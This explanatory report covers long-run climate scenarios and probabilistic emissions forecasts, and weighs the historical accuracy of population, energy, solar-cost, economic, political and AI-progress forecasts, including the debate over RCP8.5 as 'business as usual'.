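Government economists still use probabilistic inputs of this kind. In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States*, Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues (2026) applied the same probabilistic projections to several studies that had disagreed about climate damage. The estimated losses of American economic output in 2100 then ranged from 0.4% to 3.4%, a lower and narrower range than the studies had originally reported. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from different assumptions about growth and emissions.

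### Simulating the economy

Extrapolation does not explain why carbon intensity falls, so other researchers vary the inputs of models that represent energy and economic growth. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, by Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, varied population, productivity and climate sensitivity in several integrated assessment models. Ho and colleagues compared six of these models with their experts. The models' middle estimate for emissions in 2100 was 87 billion tonnes, and the experts' was 58 billion. Ho and colleagues suggest that the models' ranges may be too wide because the study treated population and economic growth as unrelated. In the small simulation, a correlation of −0.5 between the two lowers the chance that emissions exceed 126 billion tonnes only from 4.4% to 3.4%, so this assumption is probably not the main difference between the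 models and the experts.

Because large models are too slow to run millions of times, Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2022) built a small one for *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions*. In this model, economies grow as they gain workers, capital and better technology, and move from coal to oil and gas and then to energy without carbon emissions. The researchers kept only settings that fitted data from 1820 to 2019 and gave realistic shares of coal and clean energy in 2019. They also added information from Christensen's and Ho's surveys.

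Srikrishnan and colleagues got a 90% range of 1,500 to 3,000 billion tonnes for total emissions between 2020 and 2100. The top of the range depends heavily on how much coal is left in the ground. It drops to 2,600 billion with a low estimate of fossil fuel resources and rises to 3,400 billion with a high one. When they used only data from 1950 onwards, which leaves out the depressions and slower growth of earlier periods, the model projected faster growth and higher emissions in 2100. Statistical methods can't determine whether data from the nineteenth century are relevant to the twenty-first.

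For the 2022 study *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios*, David Huard and colleagues used existing simulations instead of building another model. Climate models usually start from a scenario's concentrations of carbon dioxide. The team used these models to work out which emissions would produce those concentrations, then compared the results with five sets of probabilistic emissions from four integrated assessment models. They found SSP5-8.5 unlikely after mid-century, but the simulations differed on which scenario was most likely. The integrated assessment models covered different sources of emissions and had no common set of assumptions, so the team called for modelling groups to run a coordinated experiment.

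In all of these models, someone has to decide what governments will do. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore et al., 2022) tries to simulate government policy as well. In its model, people form opinions about climate policy partly from the weather and partly from one another. Public support makes governments more likely to act, policy makes clean technology cheaper, and cheaper technology makes further policy easier. These feedbacks can leave a society with weak policies for decades and then change it quickly.

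Moore and colleagues ran the model 100,000 times after using historical observations to rule out some settings. The results fell into five groups, with warming in 2100 between 1.8 and 3.6 °C. This is the most direct attempt to forecast policy, but the hardest to check. The share of runs in each group is a sound probability only if the researchers chose the right ranges for quantities such as how quickly politicians respond to public opinion, and past data only partly constrain those ranges.

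### Inferring policy from carbon prices

In *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) estimated the likelihood of future climate policy from carbon prices. They wanted to give investors probabilities because investors can't value a company without some idea of how likely its future profits are.

Rebonato and colleagues began with 5,905 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 207 economic papers. In theory, the best carbon tax equals this cost, so each estimate can be read as a recommended tax. The highest estimate implied a tax far larger than the world economy. The team gave no weight to estimates that implied a tax larger than the world's entire output, and reduced the weight of those above a realistic limit, such as what the world spends on health care.

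On average, economists recommended a carbon price two to three times the effective price that governments charge today. Rebonato and colleagues calculated that effective price from today's carbon permits, then shifted the whole distribution of recommended prices down until its average matched it. They then converted each price into a speed at which the world cuts emissions. In their formula, the share of emissions avoided starts at 5% today and, after 75 years, reaches 35% at a speed of 0.5% a year or 79% at 2% a year. Finally, they ran a model of the economy and climate at twenty different speeds.

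The second method uses no input from the economists. It uses **maximum entropy**, which means choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits what is known, in this case that prices are above zero and their average equals today's price. The resulting curve is highest at zero and falls steadily. It gives a 50% chance of a price below 0.69 times the average and a 14% chance of a price more than twice the average.

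The two methods gave similar temperatures, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than Rebonato and colleagues suggest, because they forced both distributions to have the same average, and changing that average changed the results significantly. The results depend on the assumption that the gap between what economists recommend and what governments do will continue for the rest of the century, and a single average price today is very little evidence for that.

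*Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2026), the later version of the study, puts median warming in 2100 at 2.8 to 2.9 °C, with a 35 to 40% chance of more than 3 °C. The researchers said in 2025 that publishing such high probabilities might make the forecast wrong by persuading governments to act, but they saw little sign of this happening.

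Rebonato and colleagues also used their method to weight seven scenarios from Oxford Economics, a forecasting company. The two with the slowest cuts got more than 90% of the probability, including 57.5% for one called Climate Catastrophe. They explain that the set had almost nothing between very slow and very fast cuts, so the probability of everything in between had to be assigned to the scenarios that were available. A scenario's probability therefore depends on which other scenarios are in the set.

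### How likely is the old top scenario?

These methods are easiest to compare by what each implies about the highest scenarios of the last two generations, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. The 8.5 in both names is the approximate **radiative forcing** in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap compared with pre-industrial times.

*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) combined RFF's 10,000 emissions paths with 1,001 versions of a simple climate model that were consistent with past observations, producing about ten million possible futures. Radiative forcing exceeded 8.5 watts per square metre in 0.53% of them by 2100, in 6.9% by 2150 and in 20% by 2300.

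Emissions in 2100 exceed those in SSP5-8.5 in only 0.03% of RFF's paths. Forcing exceeds the scenario's level more often because the response of forests, oceans and methane to warming is also uncertain, so somewhat lower emissions can still lead to very high concentrations. The probability of a scenario's emissions therefore can't be used as the probability of its climate.

| Study | Climate policy assumed | Result for the old top scenario |
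|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues (2018) | No meaningful policy | Over 35% chance of higher concentrations |
| Ho and colleagues (2019) | Mild at best | 5% of experts had a middle estimate in the SSP5 range, and none above it |
| Srikrishnan and colleagues (2022) | Nothing beyond current policies | SSP5-8.5 well outside the distributions |
| Huard and colleagues (2022) | No common assumption | SSP5-8.5 unlikely after mid-century |
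| Sarofim and colleagues (2024) | Whatever RFF's experts expected | 0.03% chance of higher emissions, 0.5% of higher forcing |
| Jiang and colleagues (2025) | Current trends continue | 5% chance of emissions above 25 billion tonnes, a fifth of those in SSP5-8.5 |
| Rebonato and colleagues (2026) | Inferred from carbon prices | Low probability, but too high to neglect |

The estimates of over 35% and 0.5% rest on different policy assumptions, so they don't necessarily conflict. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus described a world without meaningful climate policy, whereas RFF's experts allowed for the policies they expected. Concentrations and forcing are also not quite the same quantity, and RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 have different emissions.

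Policy alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the chance of passing the old top scenario is 35% without meaningful policy and zero with it, an overall chance of 0.5% means that the experts saw only a 1.4% chance of a century without meaningful policy. Srikrishnan and colleagues assumed no new policies and still found SSP5-8.5 far outside their range, although their data reflected the effects of existing policies and they projected income growth below 2% a year.

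The small simulation can show how much growth and carbon intensity might contribute. The first row below uses the 2018 survey's growth rate and spread, and has carbon intensity falling at its average rate for 1960 to 2015. The last row uses the slower growth rate used earlier, and has carbon intensity falling at about its rate since 2015. The factors are uncorrelated, and the other inputs stay the same.

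| Growth in income per person | Growth in carbon intensity | Middle estimate for 2100 (billion tonnes) | Chance of more than 126 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0%, standard deviation 1.1 | −1.1% | 93 | 38% |
| 1.7%, standard deviation 0.7 | −1.1% | 75 | 23% |
| 2.0%, standard deviation 1.1 | −3.0% | 22 | 3.4% |
| 1.7%, standard deviation 0.7 | −3.0% | 18 | 0.3% |

This rough model does not reproduce either study's method, but its first row is close to the 2018 figure, and that row's middle estimate is close to the 87 billion tonnes from the six models. The last row is close to the result from Sarofim and colleagues, and RFF's own middle estimate is 17 billion tonnes. Changing carbon intensity alone reduces the chance from 38% to 3.4%, while changing growth alone reduces it only to 23%.

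Most of the gap therefore probably comes from carbon intensity, which already includes much of the effect of policy. In the University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough to offset economic growth* (2025), Raftery says carbon intensity is realistically "the only factor under some kind of policy control". A study's date therefore matters too. Sarofim and colleagues note that researchers' estimates of the chance of passing 8.5 watts by 2100 fell from over 10% to below 1% in about fourteen years, mostly because technology and policy had lowered expected emissions.

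### How much weight can one distribution bear?

Recent studies still disagree, even when their middle estimates are similar. Jiang and colleagues expect emissions of about 14 billion tonnes in 2100, and RFF's experts expect about 17 billion. But Jiang and colleagues give emissions a 5% chance of exceeding 25 billion tonnes, while RFF's experts give them the same chance of exceeding 73 billion. Jiang and colleagues put the chance of more than 3 °C of warming at 9%, and Rebonato and colleagues put it at 35 to 40%, although both groups published in 2025 and tried to account for what governments are actually doing.

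Each range covers only the uncertainty that remains after accepting a particular method, and the choice of method is often a larger source of uncertainty. An engineer who used only the range from Jiang and colleagues would regard emissions of 50 billion tonnes as practically impossible, while RFF's experts would consider them only unlikely. This gives some support to the designers of the new climate scenarios, who declined to use such estimates because the estimates rest on judgments that researchers don't widely share. Some estimates are still weaker than others. The 2018 figure, for instance, applies to a world without meaningful policy, and carbon intensity has fallen much faster since 2015 than before.

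The disagreement matters most for extreme outcomes. Suppose that someone gives a 90% weight to the estimate from Sarofim and colleagues and 10% to the assumptions behind the 2018 figure. The combined chance of passing the old top scenario is then

(0.9 × 0.5%) + (0.1 × 35%) = 4%

which is eight times the estimate that this person trusts most. Nearly all of it comes from the assumptions that the person thinks are probably wrong.

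Sarofim and colleagues call RFF's projections possibly the best available, but also advise treating the probabilities with "some skepticism, particularly in the tails", which represent rare outcomes. Their climate model leaves out the carbon dioxide and methane that thawing permafrost could release. They consider a high scenario relevant to policy if its probability is at least 1%, but accept that others might choose a different threshold. The old top scenario is below 1% for 2100 but well above it for 2150, so they argue that scientists should keep using it, though not as the most likely future.

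Srikrishnan and colleagues point out that their model can't represent countries going back to coal or replacing nuclear power stations with fossil-fuelled ones. It also leaves out any acceleration in growth, for example from automation, and any technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air. The model may therefore underestimate the chance of both very high and very low emissions.

A large number of simulations doesn't remove these problems. The 0.03% chance of exceeding the emissions of SSP5-8.5 comes from three of RFF's 10,000 paths. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere between about 0.006% and 0.09%. RFF could reduce that error by generating a million paths, but they would still depend on the same few experts and the same decision about where to cut off extreme growth.

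## How accurate have long-run forecasts and scenarios been?

Nobody can yet check a probability distribution for 2100, but people have published forecasts ten or more years ahead since the 1950s, and many of the target dates have passed. A small error doesn't prove skill, because some quantities hardly change, so it helps to compare each forecast with a simple one that needs no expertise. A **no-change forecast** keeps a quantity at its latest value, and a **trend forecast** keeps it growing at its recent rate.

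### World population

The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared United Nations and World Bank population projections with later estimates. Bulatao reports that 11 world forecasts made since 1957, some of them more than forty years ahead, missed the population of 2000 by only 2.6% on average, and all but one came within 4%.

The world had about 2.87 billion people in 1957, so a no-change forecast for 2000 would have given less than half the true figure of about 6.1 billion. A trend forecast that extended the 1950s growth rate of about 1.9% a year would have given about 6.4 billion, roughly 5% too high. By 1968, however, growth had reached 2.1% a year, and the same method would have given 6.9 billion, about 13% too high. To beat that forecast, demographers had to expect birth rates to fall, and most of them did expect this.

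Bulatao warns that errors for individual countries are much larger than the small world errors, because they partly cancel out in the world total. Keilman (1998) describes a study of six rounds of UN projections with starting years from 1950 to 1970. The UN consistently overestimated growth in developing countries after 1960, largely because China's population growth slowed so quickly. Errors in the starting population also mattered. If a census misses 5% of a country's people, a forecast that relies on it will be about 5% too low from the first year.

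Our World in Data is more critical of the earliest projections, saying that those from the 1950s were often wrong by more than 10%. The two accounts may differ partly because the 11 forecasts begin in 1957 and leave out the UN's first attempts.

Until 2014 the UN published high and low variants of its population forecasts without probabilities, so nobody can say whether its older ranges were too narrow. Its central forecast for 2100 fell from 11.2 billion people in the 2017 edition to 10.2 billion in the 2024 edition.

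### Energy use and prices in the United States

The US Energy Information Administration publishes projections every year in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. Its main projection, the reference case, assumes that current laws stay in place. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, treated the reference case as a forecast, as many users do, and compared 18 quantities with what happened. The typical errors (standard deviations) for five of them were:

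| Quantity | 2 years ahead | 8 years ahead | 12 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 2.3% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Total energy consumption | 2.8% | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Coal consumption | 6.2% | 17.4% | 20.7% |
| Oil price | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 2.7 |
| Natural gas price | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of 2.2 |

For the first three quantities, the error roughly triples between 2 and 8 years ahead. It would double if the quantities followed a random walk, and quadruple if the forecasters' only mistake were the growth rate, so the real errors probably come from both.

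Kaack and colleagues then tested the outlooks published between 2003 and 2014. A no-change forecast beat the official projection for 10 of the 18 quantities. Electricity sales, for example, stopped growing after decades of growth. Kaack and colleagues point out that this decade suited no-change forecasts unusually well. The result still shows that a 9% error can be poor when a quantity hardly changes.

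The outlooks also include alternative scenarios, for instance with higher oil prices or faster economic growth. Kaack and colleagues counted how often the true value fell between each year's highest and lowest scenarios. For projections two to nine years ahead, it did so only 13.7% of the time. If the outcomes followed a bell curve centred on the projection, the range would need to be about nine times as wide to contain 90% of them.

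The Energy Information Administration never said that its scenarios would contain any particular share of outcomes. Each scenario changes only one or a few assumptions from the reference case, whereas the actual oil price, economic growth and technology can all differ from it at once. But the agency has also described the scenarios as its way of addressing uncertainty, and a reader could easily mistake the gap between the highest and lowest scenarios for the range of likely outcomes.

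Kaack and colleagues recommend **empirical prediction intervals**, which use a forecaster's past errors to put a range around the next forecast. In the simplest version, an analyst calculates the standard deviation of all past errors at a given horizon and draws a bell curve of that width around the new projection. For electricity sales ten years ahead, the standard deviation is 8.0%, so a projection of 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours has a 90% interval of about 3,530 to 4,610 billion. For oil prices, the analyst uses the logarithm of the error because prices can rise much further than they can fall. A ten-year projection of $80 then has a 90% interval of about $16 to $390.

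They tested four versions of the method, using only data from before each forecast, and scored each with a measure that extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. The simple bell curve beat the published scenarios for all 18 quantities. Correcting the projection for its past bias made it worse for all but two quantities. For example, the agency had overestimated coal prices for years and then underestimated them for years, so correcting for the first error would have made the second one worse.

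Kaack and colleagues compare scores but do not report how many outcomes fell inside the new intervals. A score can show that one interval is better than another even when both are too narrow. The intervals also depend on future errors resembling past ones, and the record contains only 19 errors at a horizon of twelve years.

### Solar power and other technologies

The International Energy Agency badly underestimated solar power. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had around 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency's later projections repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off, but installations kept rising. Part of the gap comes from later policies, such as China's support for the industry, because the agency's main scenarios include only policies that governments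 have already adopted or announced. That excuses the agency for not foreseeing those policies, but it is less of an excuse for repeating the same error in later editions.

Models have also underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of the yearly fall between 2010 and 2020, all from integrated assessment models. The average was 2.6%, and none exceeded 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year. A panel that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and $54 at 6%, but at the actual rate it cost $20. Solar costs had already been falling by roughly 10% a year for decades, so a forecast that extended this trend would have given $35, which is still too high but much closer than any of the models.

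Way and colleagues forecast costs by extending past trends, and set the width of their ranges from tests of how far such forecasts had missed before. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond had published tests of this kind in 2016. They went back to many different dates in the cost histories of 53 technologies, forecast the following years using only earlier data, and compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Suppose that costs change by a steady average rate plus random yearly shocks of size *σ*, and that a forecaster estimates the average from *m* years of data. After *t* years, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

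*σ*√(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The *t* term comes from future shocks, and the *t*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated average. With 20 years of data, the two terms are equal for a forecast 20 years ahead, but at 80 years ahead the *t*²/*m* term is four times as large as the *t* term. Farmer and Lafond found that real errors grew roughly this way once they allowed for shocks that partly carry over into the next year.

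This is better evidence than most long-run forecasters can offer, because it covers many technologies and checks the forecast ranges as well as the central forecasts. But the tests extend only about 20 years ahead. Also, most long cost records are for technologies that succeeded, so the method may be too optimistic about new ones.

### Economic growth

Long-run forecasts of economic output can be very accurate or very poor, depending on the country. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones imagined someone in 1929 fitting a trend to American income per person since 1880 to predict its level in 1987. The prediction would have missed by only about 5%, despite the Great Depression and the Second World War. This shows that a simple trend can work for 58 years, but it doesn't show that a forecaster in 1929 could have known it would, because Jones already knew how steady American growth had been.

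Growth in most countries has been less steady. William Easterly and colleagues found in 1993 that the correlation between a country's growth in one decade and in the next was only about 0.1 to 0.3. Past growth therefore accounted for about 1% to 9% of the variation in later growth (the correlation squared). In the 1961 edition of his textbook, Paul Samuelson suggested that Soviet output might overtake American output as early as 1984. Later editions postponed the date, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without having overtaken the United States.

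Climate researchers have also tended to expect too much economic growth. Matthew Burgess and colleagues reported in 2020 that the baseline scenarios behind recent IPCC assessments overestimated growth in income per person since 2005. The statistical ranges for growth over a century, such as those of Müller, Stock and Watson, are too recent for anyone to judge whether they are wide enough.

### Emissions scenarios against emissions

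The IPCC's SRES scenarios of 2000 have now run for a quarter of a century. In the six that the IPCC chose as illustrations, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry were, in billions of tonnes:

| Scenario | 2020 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| A1B (balanced energy sources) | 44 | 48 |
| A1FI (mostly fossil fuels) | 41 | 111 |
| A2 | 40 | 106 |
| A1T (mostly other sources) | 37 | 16 |
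| B1 | 37 | 19 |
| B2 | 33 | 51 |

The world emitted about 37 billion tonnes in 2019 and 35 billion in 2020, during the pandemic, both within the range. Jiesper Pedersen, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues compared four generations of IPCC scenarios with actual emissions since 1990 and found that emissions had stayed close to the medium scenarios in each generation.

Following a scenario for twenty years is weak evidence that the world will keep following it to 2100. A1T and B1, the scenarios whose 2020 emissions came closest to actual emissions in 2019, end the century with less than half of today's emissions. B2's 2020 emissions were also close, but it ends well above today's level. A1FI has the highest emissions in 2100 but did not have the highest in 2020. In 2007 Michael Raupach and colleagues pointed out that emissions since 2000 had grown faster than in the most fossil-intensive SRES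 scenario. Growth then slowed, and by 2019 emissions were about 10% below that scenario.

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows and colleagues, presented scenarios from a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In its "standard run", growth continues into the early twenty-first century, then resources become scarce, and industrial output and population fall. In 2008 Graham Turner compared the book's scenarios with thirty years of data and found that the standard run fitted best. In 2021 Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with a later version of the model and found that two scenarios fitted about equally well, one that ended in collapse and one in which new technology prevented it. Nearly all the data came from the period in which both scenarios show growth, so the comparison could not test the book's famous prediction of collapse.

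Even over a complete forecast period, staying inside a wide range is weak evidence of skill. Suppose that a range is so wide that a team with no understanding would contain the outcome 95% of the time, and a skilled team 99% of the time. Someone who began by giving the team an even chance of being skilled should raise this after a success to only

0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%

If the forecast range were narrow enough that an unskilled team would succeed 30% of the time and a skilled team 80%, a success would raise the chance that the team is skilled from 50% to 73%.

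Statisticians can score a forecast range on both its width and how far it misses the outcome. For a 90% interval, a standard score adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If emissions turn out to be 37 billion tonnes, an interval of 30 to 50 scores 20 and an interval of 35 to 39 scores 4. If they turn out to be 42 billion, the wide interval still scores 20, but the narrow one scores 4 + (20 × 3) = 64. The factor of 20 is 2 divided by 0.1, the probability that the outcome falls outside a 90% interval. Because the factor depends on that probability, nobody can calculate this score for SRES or *The Limits to Growth* without inventing a probability for the range.

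### Experts on world politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, mostly about events one to five years ahead, and published the results in 2005. Experts did little better in their own fields than in other people's. They also had trouble beating forecasts based only on past frequencies, such as how often leaders lose office. Tetlock and his colleagues have since complained that readers exaggerated these findings. The experts did better than chance, and the study did not test forecasts of ten years or more.

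A smaller part of the project tested forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, went back to forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that each of a list of countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities for border changes and secessions. The researchers chose events that are rare but not unheard of, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance".

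The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. One baseline always predicts no change. The other gives every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that eventually happened, which no one could have known at the time.

| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | No change | True share | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
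| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts' forecasts about nuclear weapons had half the error of the better baseline, even after 25 years. Experts gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. Expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders, where both groups beat the baselines easily at ten years but only narrowly at 25.

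*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that nuclear proliferation is so technical that a well-informed outsider will miss important facts. This seems plausible, because building a bomb takes years and leaves signs that specialists can recognise, whereas a border war may follow from one leader's decision.

The results on nuclear weapons are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than they seem. The five cases in which a country declared itself a nuclear power came from only three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Anyone who had singled out those three would have scored well. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, concedes that most of the questions were probably easier than those in other forecasting competitions.

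In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. No weapon was used, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a single use by 2007 would have reversed this ranking.

### Forecasts about AI and other risks

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent tournament that combined short and long horizons. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, estimated threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, above all about the long-run threat from AI, and four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates.

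According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers, on topics such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report on these questions, finds that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Their record over three years therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's estimates for 2100. Both groups did badly on some questions about AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

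In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In March 2025 Todd projected that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had solved 94%.

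Forecasters did much better on the same test one year ahead. In Epoch AI's survey *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of hacking skills, however, the median forecast was 20 points too low. We can't infer much about 2100 from such short horizons, but these results show how quickly a reasonable forecast can fail when progress speeds up.

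### When did forecasters beat a simple baseline?

Forecasters did best when they knew about a coming change that the baseline left out. Demographers in the late 1960s expected birth rates to fall, and proliferation experts knew which governments were working on a bomb. Forecasters did worst when they wrongly expected a trend to end, as with solar power, or growth to continue, as with American electricity. Baselines can also err in either direction, so an analyst can't simply replace experts with a trend.

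Forecasts of amounts had smaller errors than forecasts of prices, but this did not make them more skilful. Amounts change slowly, which reduces the error of a no-change forecast as much as that of an expert's forecast. For slow-moving quantities, forecasters show skill mainly by anticipating changes in the growth rate.

Until recently, few forecasters stated prediction intervals for the long run, so there is little evidence on whether such intervals are too narrow. But the spread between published projections was much smaller than the typical error for both American energy and solar costs, so the spread between today's projections for 2100 is a poor substitute for a prediction interval.

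### Why the record is thin

Checking calibration requires many independent cases, and long-run forecasts provide very few. There have been only three separate 25-year periods since 1950. Suppose a method makes one forecast for each period. If its 90% intervals really contain 90% of outcomes, it has a 73% chance (0.9³) of capturing all three, but if they contain only 70%, it still has a 34% chance. Three successes in a row would be weak evidence that a method is well calibrated rather than seriously overconfident.

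Scoring more quantities adds less evidence about forecast accuracy than it seems to, because the errors are often related. Kaack and colleagues report errors for 18 quantities in more than thirty outlooks, but a recession lowers the use of electricity, coal and petrol together, and an outlook published in 2005 shares most of its errors with the one from 2006. Similarly, almost every AI forecast that Todd scored missed the same acceleration, so these misses are closer to one independent failure than to dozens.

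By the time a forecast can be checked, researchers have usually changed their methods. The UN's 1957 projections did not use the statistical model that produces its current distribution. Researchers can test a new method on old data, as Farmer and Lafond did, but they choose the method knowing roughly what happened. Kaack and colleagues found that a simple trend significantly beat the official projections for eight quantities, but they had picked the trend length that worked best in the test period.

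Old forecasts can also be impossible to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* reports that many are too vague to be judged true or false, and that the statistics needed to check a precise forecast may no longer exist decades later.

The forecasts that people still remember are not a fair sample either. If 64 people each answer six yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all six right, and a historian who finds only that person's book will wrongly conclude that its author could predict the future. People also remember spectacular failures, so the bias can go in either direction. Regular series such as the UN's projections and the *Annual Energy Outlook* avoid most of this problem, because the same organisation keeps publishing forecasts whether or not the last one was right.

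## What happened when a scenario without a probability was read as a forecast?

Nobody can score a scenario that has no probability, but many people still read one such scenario, RCP8.5, as a forecast. It was the highest of four Representative Concentration Pathways that modelling teams published in 2011. Its designers meant it as an extreme case, yet researchers and journalists came to describe it as the future to expect without climate action.

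### Why climate modellers wanted a high case

RCP8.5 describes a crowded and fairly poor world without climate policy. Population reaches 12 billion in 2100, and income per person is about $20,000 in 2005 dollars. Energy efficiency improves half as fast as it did in the late twentieth century. Clean energy stays expensive, because each doubling of renewable capacity cuts its cost by less than 10%. Demand for energy almost triples, and countries meet most of it with fossil fuels, turning coal into liquid fuel as oil becomes scarce. Coal use rises almost tenfold over the century, to about five times today's level.

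The modellers had practical reasons for including such a world. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) explains that they reviewed 324 published scenarios, whose radiative forcing in 2100 ranged from about 2.5 to more than 8 watts per square metre. They wanted four pathways that covered this range and were about 2 watts per square metre apart, so that climate models would give clearly different results for each. A high case also helps climate research because a strong warming trend is easier to distinguish from natural fluctuations.

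RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. The percentile was its rank among those scenarios, not the probability that it would happen. Van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues wrote that the pathways "should not be interpreted as forecasts or absolute bounds".

### How it became "business as usual"

Many researchers ignored this warning. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, reports that hundreds of papers called RCP8.5 "business as usual". It was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, which made it the obvious choice for researchers who wanted to compare action with inaction. Richard Moss and colleagues had warned in 2010 against using it as the reference case for the other three, because each pathway made different assumptions about population, the economy and technology.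 A matching set of social and economic scenarios, the SSPs, was supposed to solve this problem but came out in 2017, about five years late.

The paper that introduced RCP8.5 added to the confusion by calling it a "high-emission business as usual scenario". Its lead author, Keywan Riahi, told Hausfather that he had meant the high end of possible futures without climate policy and that he wished he had been clearer.

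Users also wanted to know which scenario the world was following, as PCIC's *Should the RCP 8.5 Emissions Scenario Represent "Business as Usual"?* (2021) notes. The US government's Fourth National Climate Assessment highlighted the claim that emissions were tracking RCP8.5. Glen Peters, a climate policy researcher in Norway, objected that every scenario looks on track in its early years because they all start from the same base year.

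Calling a path "business as usual" implies that it is the most likely one if policy doesn't change. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the design of the pathways, told Hausfather that this was never true of RCP8.5, because emissions get that high only if several things go the same way at once. If population, energy use per person and reliance on coal could each be low, medium or high with equal chances, independently of each other, only 1 of the 27 combinations would be high on all three, while 7 would have a middling total. The extreme combination would be more likely if the three tended to rise together. Van Vuuren's argument was about probability, although he and his colleagues had not assigned probabilities to the scenarios.

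### The dispute over coal and emissions

The assumption about coal drew the first detailed criticism. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal*, traced it to models that treated the total coal in the ground as a guide to how much people would eventually burn. They found that this error had distorted long-run energy scenarios since the 1970s. After correcting for it, they judged RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely", which in IPCC usage means a probability of at most 1%. They concluded that the scenario should not be a priority for scientific research or a benchmark for policy studies.

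In a comment in *Nature* in 2020, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They did not object to studying RCP8.5 as a worst case, but argued that it became less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. Scientific American reported the concern that unreasonable scenarios could make climate targets look harder to reach than they are. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think the change was very substantive. The phrase probably mattered more than that, because readers had no other indication of how likely the scenario was.

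Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They added up carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 and found the total was within 1% of the scenario's. They also found RCP8.5 matched likely total emissions up to 2050 better than the other pathways. Warming depends mainly on total emissions, so this was a sensible quantity to compare.

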